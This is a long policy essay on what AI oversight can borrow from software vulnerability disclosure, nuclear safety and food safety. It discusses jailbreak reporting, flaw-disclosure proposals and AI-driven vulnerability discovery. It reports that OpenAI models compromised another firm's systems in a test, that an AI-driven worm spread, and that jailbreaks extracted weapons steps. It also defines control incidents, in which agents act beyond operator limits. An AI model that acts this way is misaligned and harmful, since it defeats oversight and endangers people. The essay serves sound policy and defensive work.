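# What AI oversight can borrow from software vulnerability disclosure, nuclear safety and food safety

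## The three fields and why AI policy looks to them

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what is wrong with AI systems, telling the people who can act on it, and making sure they do. Governments and AI companies are still working out how to organize this, and much of what they propose comes from practices that older industries developed in response to problems. Software companies accept reports of security holes from strangers. US nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at power plants. Food producers can recall one day's output of ground beef from stores in several states.

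### What the three systems are for

Software vulnerability disclosure exists to get security holes repaired before attackers use them. The people who find the holes are often academics, hobbyists or freelance testers who do not work for the company that wrote the program. In the 1990s, finders and software makers disagreed about what should happen after a discovery. A researcher who reported a hole privately might get no reply for months, or might be contacted by a lawyer. Some gave up on private reports and posted full details to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993, because they believed companies would repair holes only if publicly embarrassed. Software makers objected that these posts also taught attackers how to break in. Much of the field settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately to those who can fix the hole, then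 publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and if cooling fails, the core can melt. Nuclear safety systems exist mainly to prevent that and, if it happens, to keep the radioactive material inside the building. Accidents drove much of their growth: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami. Early rules dealt largely with hardware, but the accidents drew attention to operators' training, managers' habits, and whether warnings at one plant reached the people running others.

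Food safety systems keep harmful microbes, chemicals and objects out of food, and recall food when prevention fails. For much of the twentieth century, American meat inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In the winter of 1992–93, undercooked hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of E. coli at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. After such outbreaks, regulators began to require companies to identify in advance where contamination could enter and to control those points. Tracing contaminated food was a separate problem. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from a single peanut processor turned up in thousands of products that other companies had made with its ingredients, and those companies had to find them all.

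### Why people who work on AI look there

The general case for borrowing from other industries starts with the complexity of AI systems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents. They add that checks before a model's release may miss problems, since new abilities and uses can appear afterwards. If some failures will get through, somebody has to collect and learn from them, and other industries have long practice at that. Wei and Heim studied nine, including nuclear power and cybersecurity.

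The US government already borrows from software security in its AI guidance. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own) when they act outside their instructions. NIST took part through CAISSI, its AI testing and standards center. A few months earlier, OpenAI's models had compromised another AI company's systems during a badly safeguarded test, as Matias and Zhang recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) cites NIST's existing cybersecurity framework throughout,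 so that a security team can see which of its current controls apply. After a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the institute's cybersecurity incident guidelines as future work.

People who want something firmer than voluntary practices look to nuclear power. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) called for a new federal agency and named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reported that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier releases.

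Food gets less attention. Wei and Heim's nine industries do not include it, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, covers food regulation in its briefing *Mission critical* (2023), alongside medicines, transport, finance, energy and communications.

### The vocabulary

People in these fields give some everyday words stricter meanings. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet, such as raw chicken juice on a cutting board. A flaw is any property of an AI system that lets it cause unwanted effects. A shop's chatbot that invents refund rules has a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it. A vulnerability is narrower: a weakness in software that an attacker can use to break its security. A baby monitor has a vulnerability if it accepts the factory password from anyone on the internet.

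An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a safety limit, as when a car's brakes fail and it hits a wall. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but did not, as when the same brakes fail on an empty road and the car rolls to a stop. A recall means removing or correcting a product already in circulation. A carmaker carries out a recall when it asks owners to bring their cars in for new brakes, or when it corrects the braking software wirelessly.

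Wei and Heim arrange most of these terms in a sequence. A hazard exists within a system, the system interacts with the outside world, and then either a near miss or actual harm follows. They call both outcomes "incidents". The stricter usage, which keeps near misses separate, is more useful because a law that requires companies to report incidents may or may not cover near misses.

NIST, NSA and CISA keep them separate too. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where the computer system is the target. This difference matters for everything AI oversight borrows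 from ordinary security work. An agent that makes unauthorized payments could cause a control incident without any break-in.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Someone using ChatGPT sends and receives text over the internet but never has the file, and the provider can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot change or switch off the copies people already have. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models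 on local machines, beyond any provider's control, could drive a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm could also change its tactics as it spread.

### How the fields compare

| | Software | Nuclear power | Food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary? | Yes, constantly | Seldom; sabotage is a separate concern | Seldom, apart from fraud and tampering | Yes: people who misuse models, and at times the agent itself |
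| How many operators? | Millions | Roughly 400 reactors worldwide | Millions of farms, plants and kitchens | Few frontier developers, very many users of open-weight models |
| How visible is harm? | Often hidden for months | Instruments catch most abnormal events | People fall ill, but the source is often hard to trace | Mixed; some events surface only when a company looks |
| Can anyone measure the risk? | Severity scores, weaker estimates of likelihood | Yes, as estimated accident frequencies | Largely, by temperature readings and laboratory tests | Tests of ability, no agreed estimate of likelihood |
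| Can anyone locate the product? | In part | Yes | In part, through batch records | Hosted: yes. Open-weight: no |
| How fast does the technology change? | Weeks | Decades | Years | Months |

The AI column is the least settled. The 2026 evidence on visibility is discouraging. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's failed test, other developers looked for similar events at their own firms and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. On measurement, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to score the severity of control incidents but list severity scores among the areas for future work. The column also groups together two different kinds of model. A hosted frontier model has one known operator and one known location, like a nuclear plant, while an open-weight model is closer to a batch of food that anyone can duplicate for free.

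### What earlier comparisons found

People who look for the right analogy for AI tend not to find one. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organization RAND, examines four technologies whose governance influential people already hold up as a model: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It compares how serious their risks were, whether they had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether there was something physical to control.

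Much of his argument depends on that last trait. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could monitor fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Encryption was mostly code and knowledge, and American export controls failed to contain either. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, he considers the internet's looser arrangements sufficient. If AI is dangerous and cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific bodies worked out shared rules, and he warns against repeating the encryption controls. He concludes that AI resembles all of these examples but does not fully match any of them.

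The conditions he treated as alternatives now hold at the same time. Frontier models fit the expensive case reasonably well, and the Toronto worm suggests that open-weight models can fit the cheap one. The study's nuclear case is about weapons, which leaves out power plants. Reactor regulators need different tools from treaty inspectors because they license publicly known machines and want them to run safely for sixty years, while inspectors try to stop a technology from spreading.

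Even the reactor regulator is a disputed model for AI oversight. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) rejects nuclear power as a guide because its technology hardly changes, whereas a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months. The commentary recommends drawing on a different field for each trait of AI risk: financial markets for speed, cybersecurity for adversaries, company-wide risk management for breadth, and environmental assessment for harms to society at large. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also identifies speed as the main difference from nuclear technology, but refers to how fast AI spreads, given its far lower barriers to entry.

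The objection applies to some nuclear practices but not others. Estimating how often a pump fails requires years of data on the same kind of pump, and AI developers will not get years of data on the same model. But they could be required to telephone the regulator within hours of an emergency without having such data. Rapid spread is the harder problem, because it undermines any practice that relies on knowing who the operators are.

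Hatz (2025) defends the comparison more generally in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, intangible, fast-moving and largely in private hands, and that people disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz answers that even a loose analogy can supply concepts, show what will not work, and open ambitious proposals to discussion. This is a reasonable defense of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying a particular institution, which Hatz grants would require close similarity. The reviewed works on domestic safety regulation, the most relevant to power plants, are relatively new and, in Hatz's judgment, quite optimistic.

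Analogies can also mislead without anyone noticing. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 of them and describes a 2011 experiment on crime policy. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned more toward law and order, while those who read about a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though a majority in both groups still favored law and order. LawAI warns that treating AI as a "product" leads regulators to product-safety law, which may overlook risks that arise during development. Using food recalls or software patches as models for AI oversight also treats AI as a product. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents covers training and evaluation, when there may be no product to recall yet.

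The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that AI has no perfect analogue, but it draws a blunter lesson from other sectors about legal powers and funding. Regulation in every sector it examined rests on statute, and none treats voluntary standards as sufficient. In 2022 Britain's Food Standards Agency spent about £100 million and had 2,945 staff, while its Office for Nuclear Regulation spent about £90 million and had 671. The government had at the time committed a total of £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce. Software security was not on the institute's list, and it fits this pattern less well because coordinated disclosure developed largely by custom and legislators became involved late.

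### Five questions for every mechanism

If whole industries match AI badly, it makes more sense to compare one mechanism at a time and ask what each needs to work. The following sections test each mechanism with five questions, which are a working tool for this comparison and do not come from the studies above.

1. Can anyone identify the fault? A software engineer can usually point to the faulty lines of code. Someone who gets a model to misbehave can show the behavior, often without knowing what in the model produces it, and the same request may not produce it twice.
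2. Can anyone fix it? A patch closes a particular hole. Retraining a model or adding a filter may make bad behavior rarer without removing it.
3. Can anyone find the product? A recall depends on this, and so does any order to switch a system off.
4. Do operators share an interest in one another's safety? An accident at one nuclear plant turns the public against all of them, which gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece of October 2026, calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" in a similar spirit. But part of what he describes is a race, in which one firm's recklessness pushes its rivals to follow, and that pulls the other way.
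5. Does anyone measure the risk? A meat plant can set a cooking temperature because laboratories know what temperature kills the bacteria. Without some such number, an inspector can check only whether a company followed its own plan.

Some mechanisms can still work when the answer is no. Companies can report a near miss that nobody yet understands, and an inspector can notice that an alarm has been ringing for a week, even with no estimate of what might result. A recall, however, can't work if nobody knows where the copies are.

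## How outsiders report flaws: coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a routine that software companies and the outsiders who find flaws in their products use to deal with each other. AI developers follow it for ordinary security holes in their websites and servers, but they have adopted much less of it for flaws in their models, and some doubt that it suits them.

### From discovery to publication

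Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router lets anyone on the internet change its settings. She writes a report on which versions are affected and how to reproduce the problem. Such reports often include a short program that demonstrates the attack. She sends hers privately to the vendor (the security field's term for whoever makes or maintains a product). The vendor acknowledges the report so she knows a person has read it.

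The vendor's engineers then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether someone else has already reported it, and judging how much damage an attacker could do. If they confirm the flaw, they write a patch, test that it works without breaking anything else, and release it. Until the release, the vendor and the reporter keep the details private, under what is called an embargo. Then one or both of them publish an advisory, usually with a catalog number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

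Two international standards describe this routine. ISO 29147 covers how a vendor receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories, and ISO 30111 covers how the vendor handles those reports internally. Katie Moussouris, a co-author of ISO 30111 who runs the consultancy Luta Security, argues that finding bugs was never the hardest part and that most organizations have neglected triage, repair and testing for decades.

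Finders and vendors argue mostly about the length of the embargo. Keeping a flaw secret protects users until an attacker finds it, but after that it leaves them exposed without warning. A vendor that controls the publication date also has little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

### Deadlines and what they achieve

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, made fixed disclosure deadlines famous. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some were never released.

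Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report of a flaw to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can deliver one within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90.

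In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would start telling the public about each report within about a week of making it (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the vendor, product and deadline, but no technical details. Willis was thinking of components such as chips and their drivers. A chipmaker's patch protects phone users only after the phone maker ships it and they install it. With an early notice, the phone maker knows to expect a patch.

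Most vendors meet the deadline. Google Project Zero counted 1,927 reports under its 90-day rule with the grace period between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Schoen (2022) reported that only one bug went unfixed past its deadline in 2021, though vendors used the grace period for 14 percent. The average fix that year took 52 days, down from 80 in 2018. Google's own products have done worse lately. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's public tracker listed six overdue reports, five of them about Pixel phones or Android.

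It is harder to show that the deadlines made vendors respond faster. Project Zero says that one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, but there was no comparison group, and companies were also moving to faster updates for other reasons. The team also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from vendors delaying other finders' reports.

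The economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to isolate the effect of publicity statistically. They concluded in 2010 that once a vulnerability became public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software data blog Shape of Code, reanalyzed data they had released, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The blogger attributes this to finders keeping the most dangerous vulnerabilities private and vendors fixing those first.

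After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, he estimated that patches for privately reported holes took 35 percent longer, or 63 percent in a revised model. These estimates deserve little weight. The first model explains only about 15 percent of the variation, by his own account a very poor fit. Its printed coefficients also seem to contradict his estimate, because the averaged coefficient for private reports is positive, which in this type of model means that the patch arrives sooner. Both analyses compared holes that were public with holes that were not, so neither tested the effect of a deadline, which works through the threat of publication.

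Vendors' main objection is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero answers that its reports usually cover only one of several weaknesses an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in. Patches also tend to follow soon after a missed deadline. Project Zero's reply assumes that turning a report into an attack takes a lot of work, but for AI models it can take very little.

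### Payment and legal protection

Some vendors offer bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for reports of flaws, with rules about which systems a finder may test and how far she may go. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programs for many companies. Bounties attract skilled people who would otherwise spend their time on something else, but the money often comes with a nondisclosure agreement. If the agreement has no end date, the finder can never publish and the vendor faces no deadline to fix the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling a company about its own faults.

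Other finders stay silent because they fear a lawsuit. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to computers, and testing a stranger's system can look like that. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who report in good faith from specified legal consequences. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, and many vendors promise not to sue people who follow their rules. Each promise binds only the party that makes it, so a vendor's safe harbor does not stop a prosecutor or another company. In July 2026 cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly published guidance on running a disclosure program. The guidance includes safe-harbor language, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

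### When several vendors share one hole

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The weakness affected many vendors' products. If one vendor had released a patch alone, attackers could have studied it and attacked the products that were still unpatched, so the vendors prepared their patches in secret and released them together. Moussouris started a program at Microsoft that year to coordinate such cases. In an essay for Luta Security, she writes that the infrastructure of the time was built for a small, select group rather than a crowd.

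A neutral coordinator often does this work. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. A finder who cannot reach a vendor, or would have to contact thirty of them, can send one report there. Its staff work out which vendors are affected, bring them into a private discussion and agree on a publication date, so no vendor can keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

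Telling more people also creates risks. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those whose products have the flaw, because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches. Complicated cases can also take longer than any standard deadline allows, though the team has extended its deadlines in only ten of about 2,100 cases. One was Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several chipmakers' processors, which it published after 216 days.

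### Proposals for AI models

Flaws shared across different companies' products are unusual in software but common in AI. Developers build their models in similar ways, and a request that makes one model misbehave often works on competitors' models too. Security programs were also not designed for the range of ways a model can fail, from leaking personal data to giving bad medical advice. For this reason, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process.

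A year later, 34 authors from AI, law, security and social science worked out what such a process might contain. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), base the process on a standard report. Whoever finds the flaw records the system tested, the time, what happened, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies the behavior violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also give the share of relevant requests that produce the bad answer, so a single screenshot would not be enough.

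They also want developers to write rules of engagement for outside testers and to promise not to take legal action against a tester without evidence that the tester broke those rules. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a careful test may involve either. They want developers who pay only for reports of security holes to pay for reports of safety flaws too. They propose a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who can act on it, including companies that host models or build apps on them. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the embargo, consider requests to extend it, and inform the public last.

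Part of the process for reporting AI flaws now exists as software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The paper found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail.

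FLARE-AI, the tool they built, is meant to satisfy both. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing such evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. The finder can then download the report or choose recipients from a list, and the tool keeps no central copy that an attacker could steal.

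*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the launch of a tool for reporting AI flaws. At launch, the demonstration version sent reports to only a few organizations. CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University says its experts will review the reports and, where warranted, coordinate disclosure with the companies concerned. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

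Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus more narrowly on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and above all on universal ones that work across many kinds of dangerous request. Both have found jailbreaks professionally, Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They want developers to act first, on their own, by keeping a reporting channel open all year, publishing the criteria they use to grade severity, and routinely sharing jailbreak data with other developers. NDAs could still cover harmful outputs and the exact wording of requests, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also warn governments and other affected developers.

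An independent clearinghouse would follow in the medium term. It would take in reports, grade them against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

Longpre and Appel want people to be able to report flaws anonymously, while the clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report. Identity checks are easier to defend for reports of a way to get a model's help with nerve agents than for reports of a chatbot that insults its users, so a single center would probably need both rules.

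### What developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table draws on their account, the survey by Longpre and colleagues, and the companies' own policies.

| Developer | Where an outsider can report misbehavior by a model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; open program for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5; email address for other safety problems | Bounty: admission by application, and no publication without consent, even after a fix. Cyber program: open to all and unpaid, no NDA, publication once the timing is settled |
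| OpenAI | Paid bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks; form for reporting harmful content | Bounty: admission by application, and an NDA covers all findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form; its AI bounty covers some attacks on models but not harmful content | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | Its security program excludes jailbreaks | None stated |

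A company can have an email address for reporting flaws and still not respond meaningfully to reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that liability is part of the reason, since a written record that a company knew of a danger can later help someone who sues it.

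Anthropic's two programs show that a developer can work under quite different terms. The open one appeared after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber abilities within days of its launch, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programs to that pressure. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous even after every model has stopped giving them. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret forever, but it does not explain why a finder is forbidden to say that a jailbreak existed and that the company took four months to deal with it.

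Legal protection is just as patchy. Jailbreak testing violates most developers' usage policies, and if a security program excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbor may not cover people who look for them. Anthropic's older disclosure program on HackerOne, since merged into its bounty program, included the platform's standard safe harbor but left the entry for an AI-specific safe harbor blank.

### An invented case: one flaw, five developers

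Suppose a coordination center of this kind is open in 2027. On March 1 a researcher notices that a shopping assistant, told to keep customer files confidential, sometimes reveals a customer's home address. The assistant runs on a model by a developer called Alder. Over the next week she creates test files with fictitious customers and makes 200 attempts on each of five models, Alder's and four others. All five leak. She needed permission under five sets of terms for these tests, and a safe harbor from Alder alone would not have protected her from the other four developers.

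She sends one report to the center on March 8. Its staff reproduce the leak, and on March 11 they notify all five developers, with a 90-day embargo that ends on June 9.

| Developer | Leaks in 200 attempts | What it did | Leaks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (hosted) | 62 | Added a filter, April 2 | 4 |
| Birch (hosted) | 36 | Added a filter, April 9 | 2 |
| Cedar (hosted) | 54 | Retrained the model, May 24 | 10 |
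| Dogwood (hosted) | 18 | Denied there was a flaw until May 20; added a filter, June 4 | 6 |
| Elm (open-weight) | 68 | Published a new version, June 1 | 8 in the new version, 68 in every old copy |

Dogwood argues at first that its model treats confidentiality as a preference and that it was never guaranteed. The center's staff point to Dogwood's privacy policy, and the company concedes. On June 9 the center publishes the names of the models, the dates and the leak rates before and after, but leaves out the wording of the requests.

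For the four hosted models, the last step works better than it does in software. Once Alder switches on its filter, every customer has it, so nobody needs 30 days to install a fix. Elm can announce a new version but can't make shops switch to it. Shops running the old one do have a good reason to switch, because the leaked addresses belong to their own customers.

If the flaw had instead let people get help with weapons, the person running the old copy might be someone who wants that help. He would not install a patch, and no waiting period would make it safe to publish the method. Elm might even reveal the method by publishing a corrected version, if someone compared the two models closely enough.

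### Where models differ from software

The most basic difference, as the leak rates in the example show, is that a model may misbehave in one attempt out of a hundred, while a software hole is usually there or not. A developer that tries such a request 100 times has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no failure, and could then honestly tell the finder that it cannot reproduce the flaw. Repairs are hard to check for the same reason. It takes about 300 clean attempts to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and even then a service that handles a million such requests a day could produce up to 10,000 failures daily. The frequency figures that Longpre and Appel ask for address much of this problem, provided that the finder and developer test the same version under the same settings.

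It is less clear what should count as a fix. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program because it believes that solving them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But their article also cites research by one of them that supports Google's view. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models just by combining simple, public techniques, so a developer that blocks one still has many others to fix.

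That weakens the case for requiring a complete fix by a deadline, but a deadline could still require the failure rate to fall below an agreed level, with the remaining rate published. Software vendors do something similar when they issue a temporary workaround before the real patch.

A developer may also deny that the behavior is a fault. Security engineers seldom have this argument, and Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with vendors about a vulnerability's severity. When a vendor declines to fix a bug, the team publishes the details, reasoning that a harmless bug doesn't need to be kept secret. Such disputes will be common with AI models, because people disagree about how frankly a chatbot should discuss drugs or whether its jokes about a politician are unfair. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behavior.

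Judging reports by the developer's own published policies, as in the Dogwood case, settles some disputes but holds a company with vague policies to a weak standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a finder appeal to an independent expert. If the company's leaders overruled the expert, they would have to sign off on the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. Project Zero's method works for disputes about tone or bias, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, because the jailbreak would become public if the company wrongly rejected the report.

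Publishing the details of a flaw is generally more dangerous for AI than for software. Project Zero can release details because an attacker usually needs skill and time to turn them into a working attack, whereas a jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. The sensible approach is to publish the facts people need to hold developers to account, such as dates and failure rates, and withhold the jailbreak itself. Outsiders then have to trust whoever checked the jailbreak, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer check it.

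A technique from software could help the finder. For each vulnerability it has reported or plans to report in other people's code, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details that reveals nothing about them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that they match. Someone who finds a jailbreak could do the same to prove that she had the method by the day she published the hash, even if the method stays secret for years.

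Finally, each developer benefits from hearing about flaws that rivals learned of first, but would rather not disclose its own. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the forum to publish how much its members actually share.

### AI that finds holes in bulk

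AI companies are still deciding how to handle reports of flaws in their own models, but they have begun sending out thousands of reports about flaws in others' software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find security flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain in their spare time.

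According to Luta Security, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to maintainers. Anthropic's own count for November 2, which includes its other models, was 37,966 possible vulnerabilities and 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported vulnerabilities, about one in eight. The patched share should rise, because many of the reports were recent.

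Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94 percent of them real. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now how quickly people can triage, report and repair the flaws. Techzine reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

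Some people who use AI to look for vulnerabilities are less careful. The CVE Program (2026), which assigns the catalog numbers, held an online forum in July that drew registrations from more than 700 people in 70 countries. Participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and invented vulnerabilities, and of real findings buried in pages of generated text. Several speakers thought the concern was exaggerated, because attackers use only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. That may reassure a bank deciding what to patch first, but it is less reassuring to a volunteer who has to read every report to find out which ones matter.

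Bulk discovery also weakens the case for an embargo, which protects users only while nobody else finds the same hole. Stanley (2026) coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, he wrote that he was tempted to treat anything found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop handling it in secret. He also worried that AI services might learn from what researchers and maintainers type into them and reveal secrets to other users. A day later he added that the processes at his projects, which keep reports private for at most 90 days, were "bursting at the seams".

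Anthropic and OpenAI both expect a surge in vulnerability reports but have drawn opposite conclusions about deadlines. For reports made from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the standard 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. It also promises to suggest patches where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports.

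OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company sets no deadline because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the hole or the vendor has not acted diligently. Which company is right depends largely on how quickly other people's AI tools will find the same holes. If they will find them within weeks, 90 days is too long, even if the maintainers are tired.

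Both companies hold other vendors to a stricter disclosure standard than they accept themselves. Each reserves the right to publish a vulnerability in another vendor's product without that vendor's consent, but neither lets participants in its own weapons-related bounty program publish flaws without its consent.

Fixing flaws faster would relieve the pressure more than any change to the deadline. At the July forum, a speaker from the bank Capital One described using AI to write fixes, about 80 percent of which needed no changes after human review. Volunteer projects may not be able to afford this. In July 2026 the US government launched an initiative called Gold Eagle to check AI-found vulnerabilities, remove duplicates and help coordinate patches. It passes reports on through CERT/CC's platform, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI.

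A coordination center for model flaws should also expect a flood of reports. FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to dozens of recipients, and an AI agent can fill in a six-field form as quickly as a person can read it. Someone still has to run each test a few hundred times to find out whether the flaw is real, so a center with a good form but a small staff could have a backlog within weeks of opening.

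## Naming faults and grading their severity

A coordination center with a backlog has to know which reports describe the same flaw and which to open first. Software security struggled with both in the 1990s. Companies that sold scanning tools each had their own names for vulnerabilities, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found two vulnerabilities or the same one twice. Shared names solve that problem. A shared severity scale helps the center decide which reports to open first. Rules need one too, because a law can require action on every "level 3" event only if all the companies mean the same thing by level 3.

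### A number for each vulnerability

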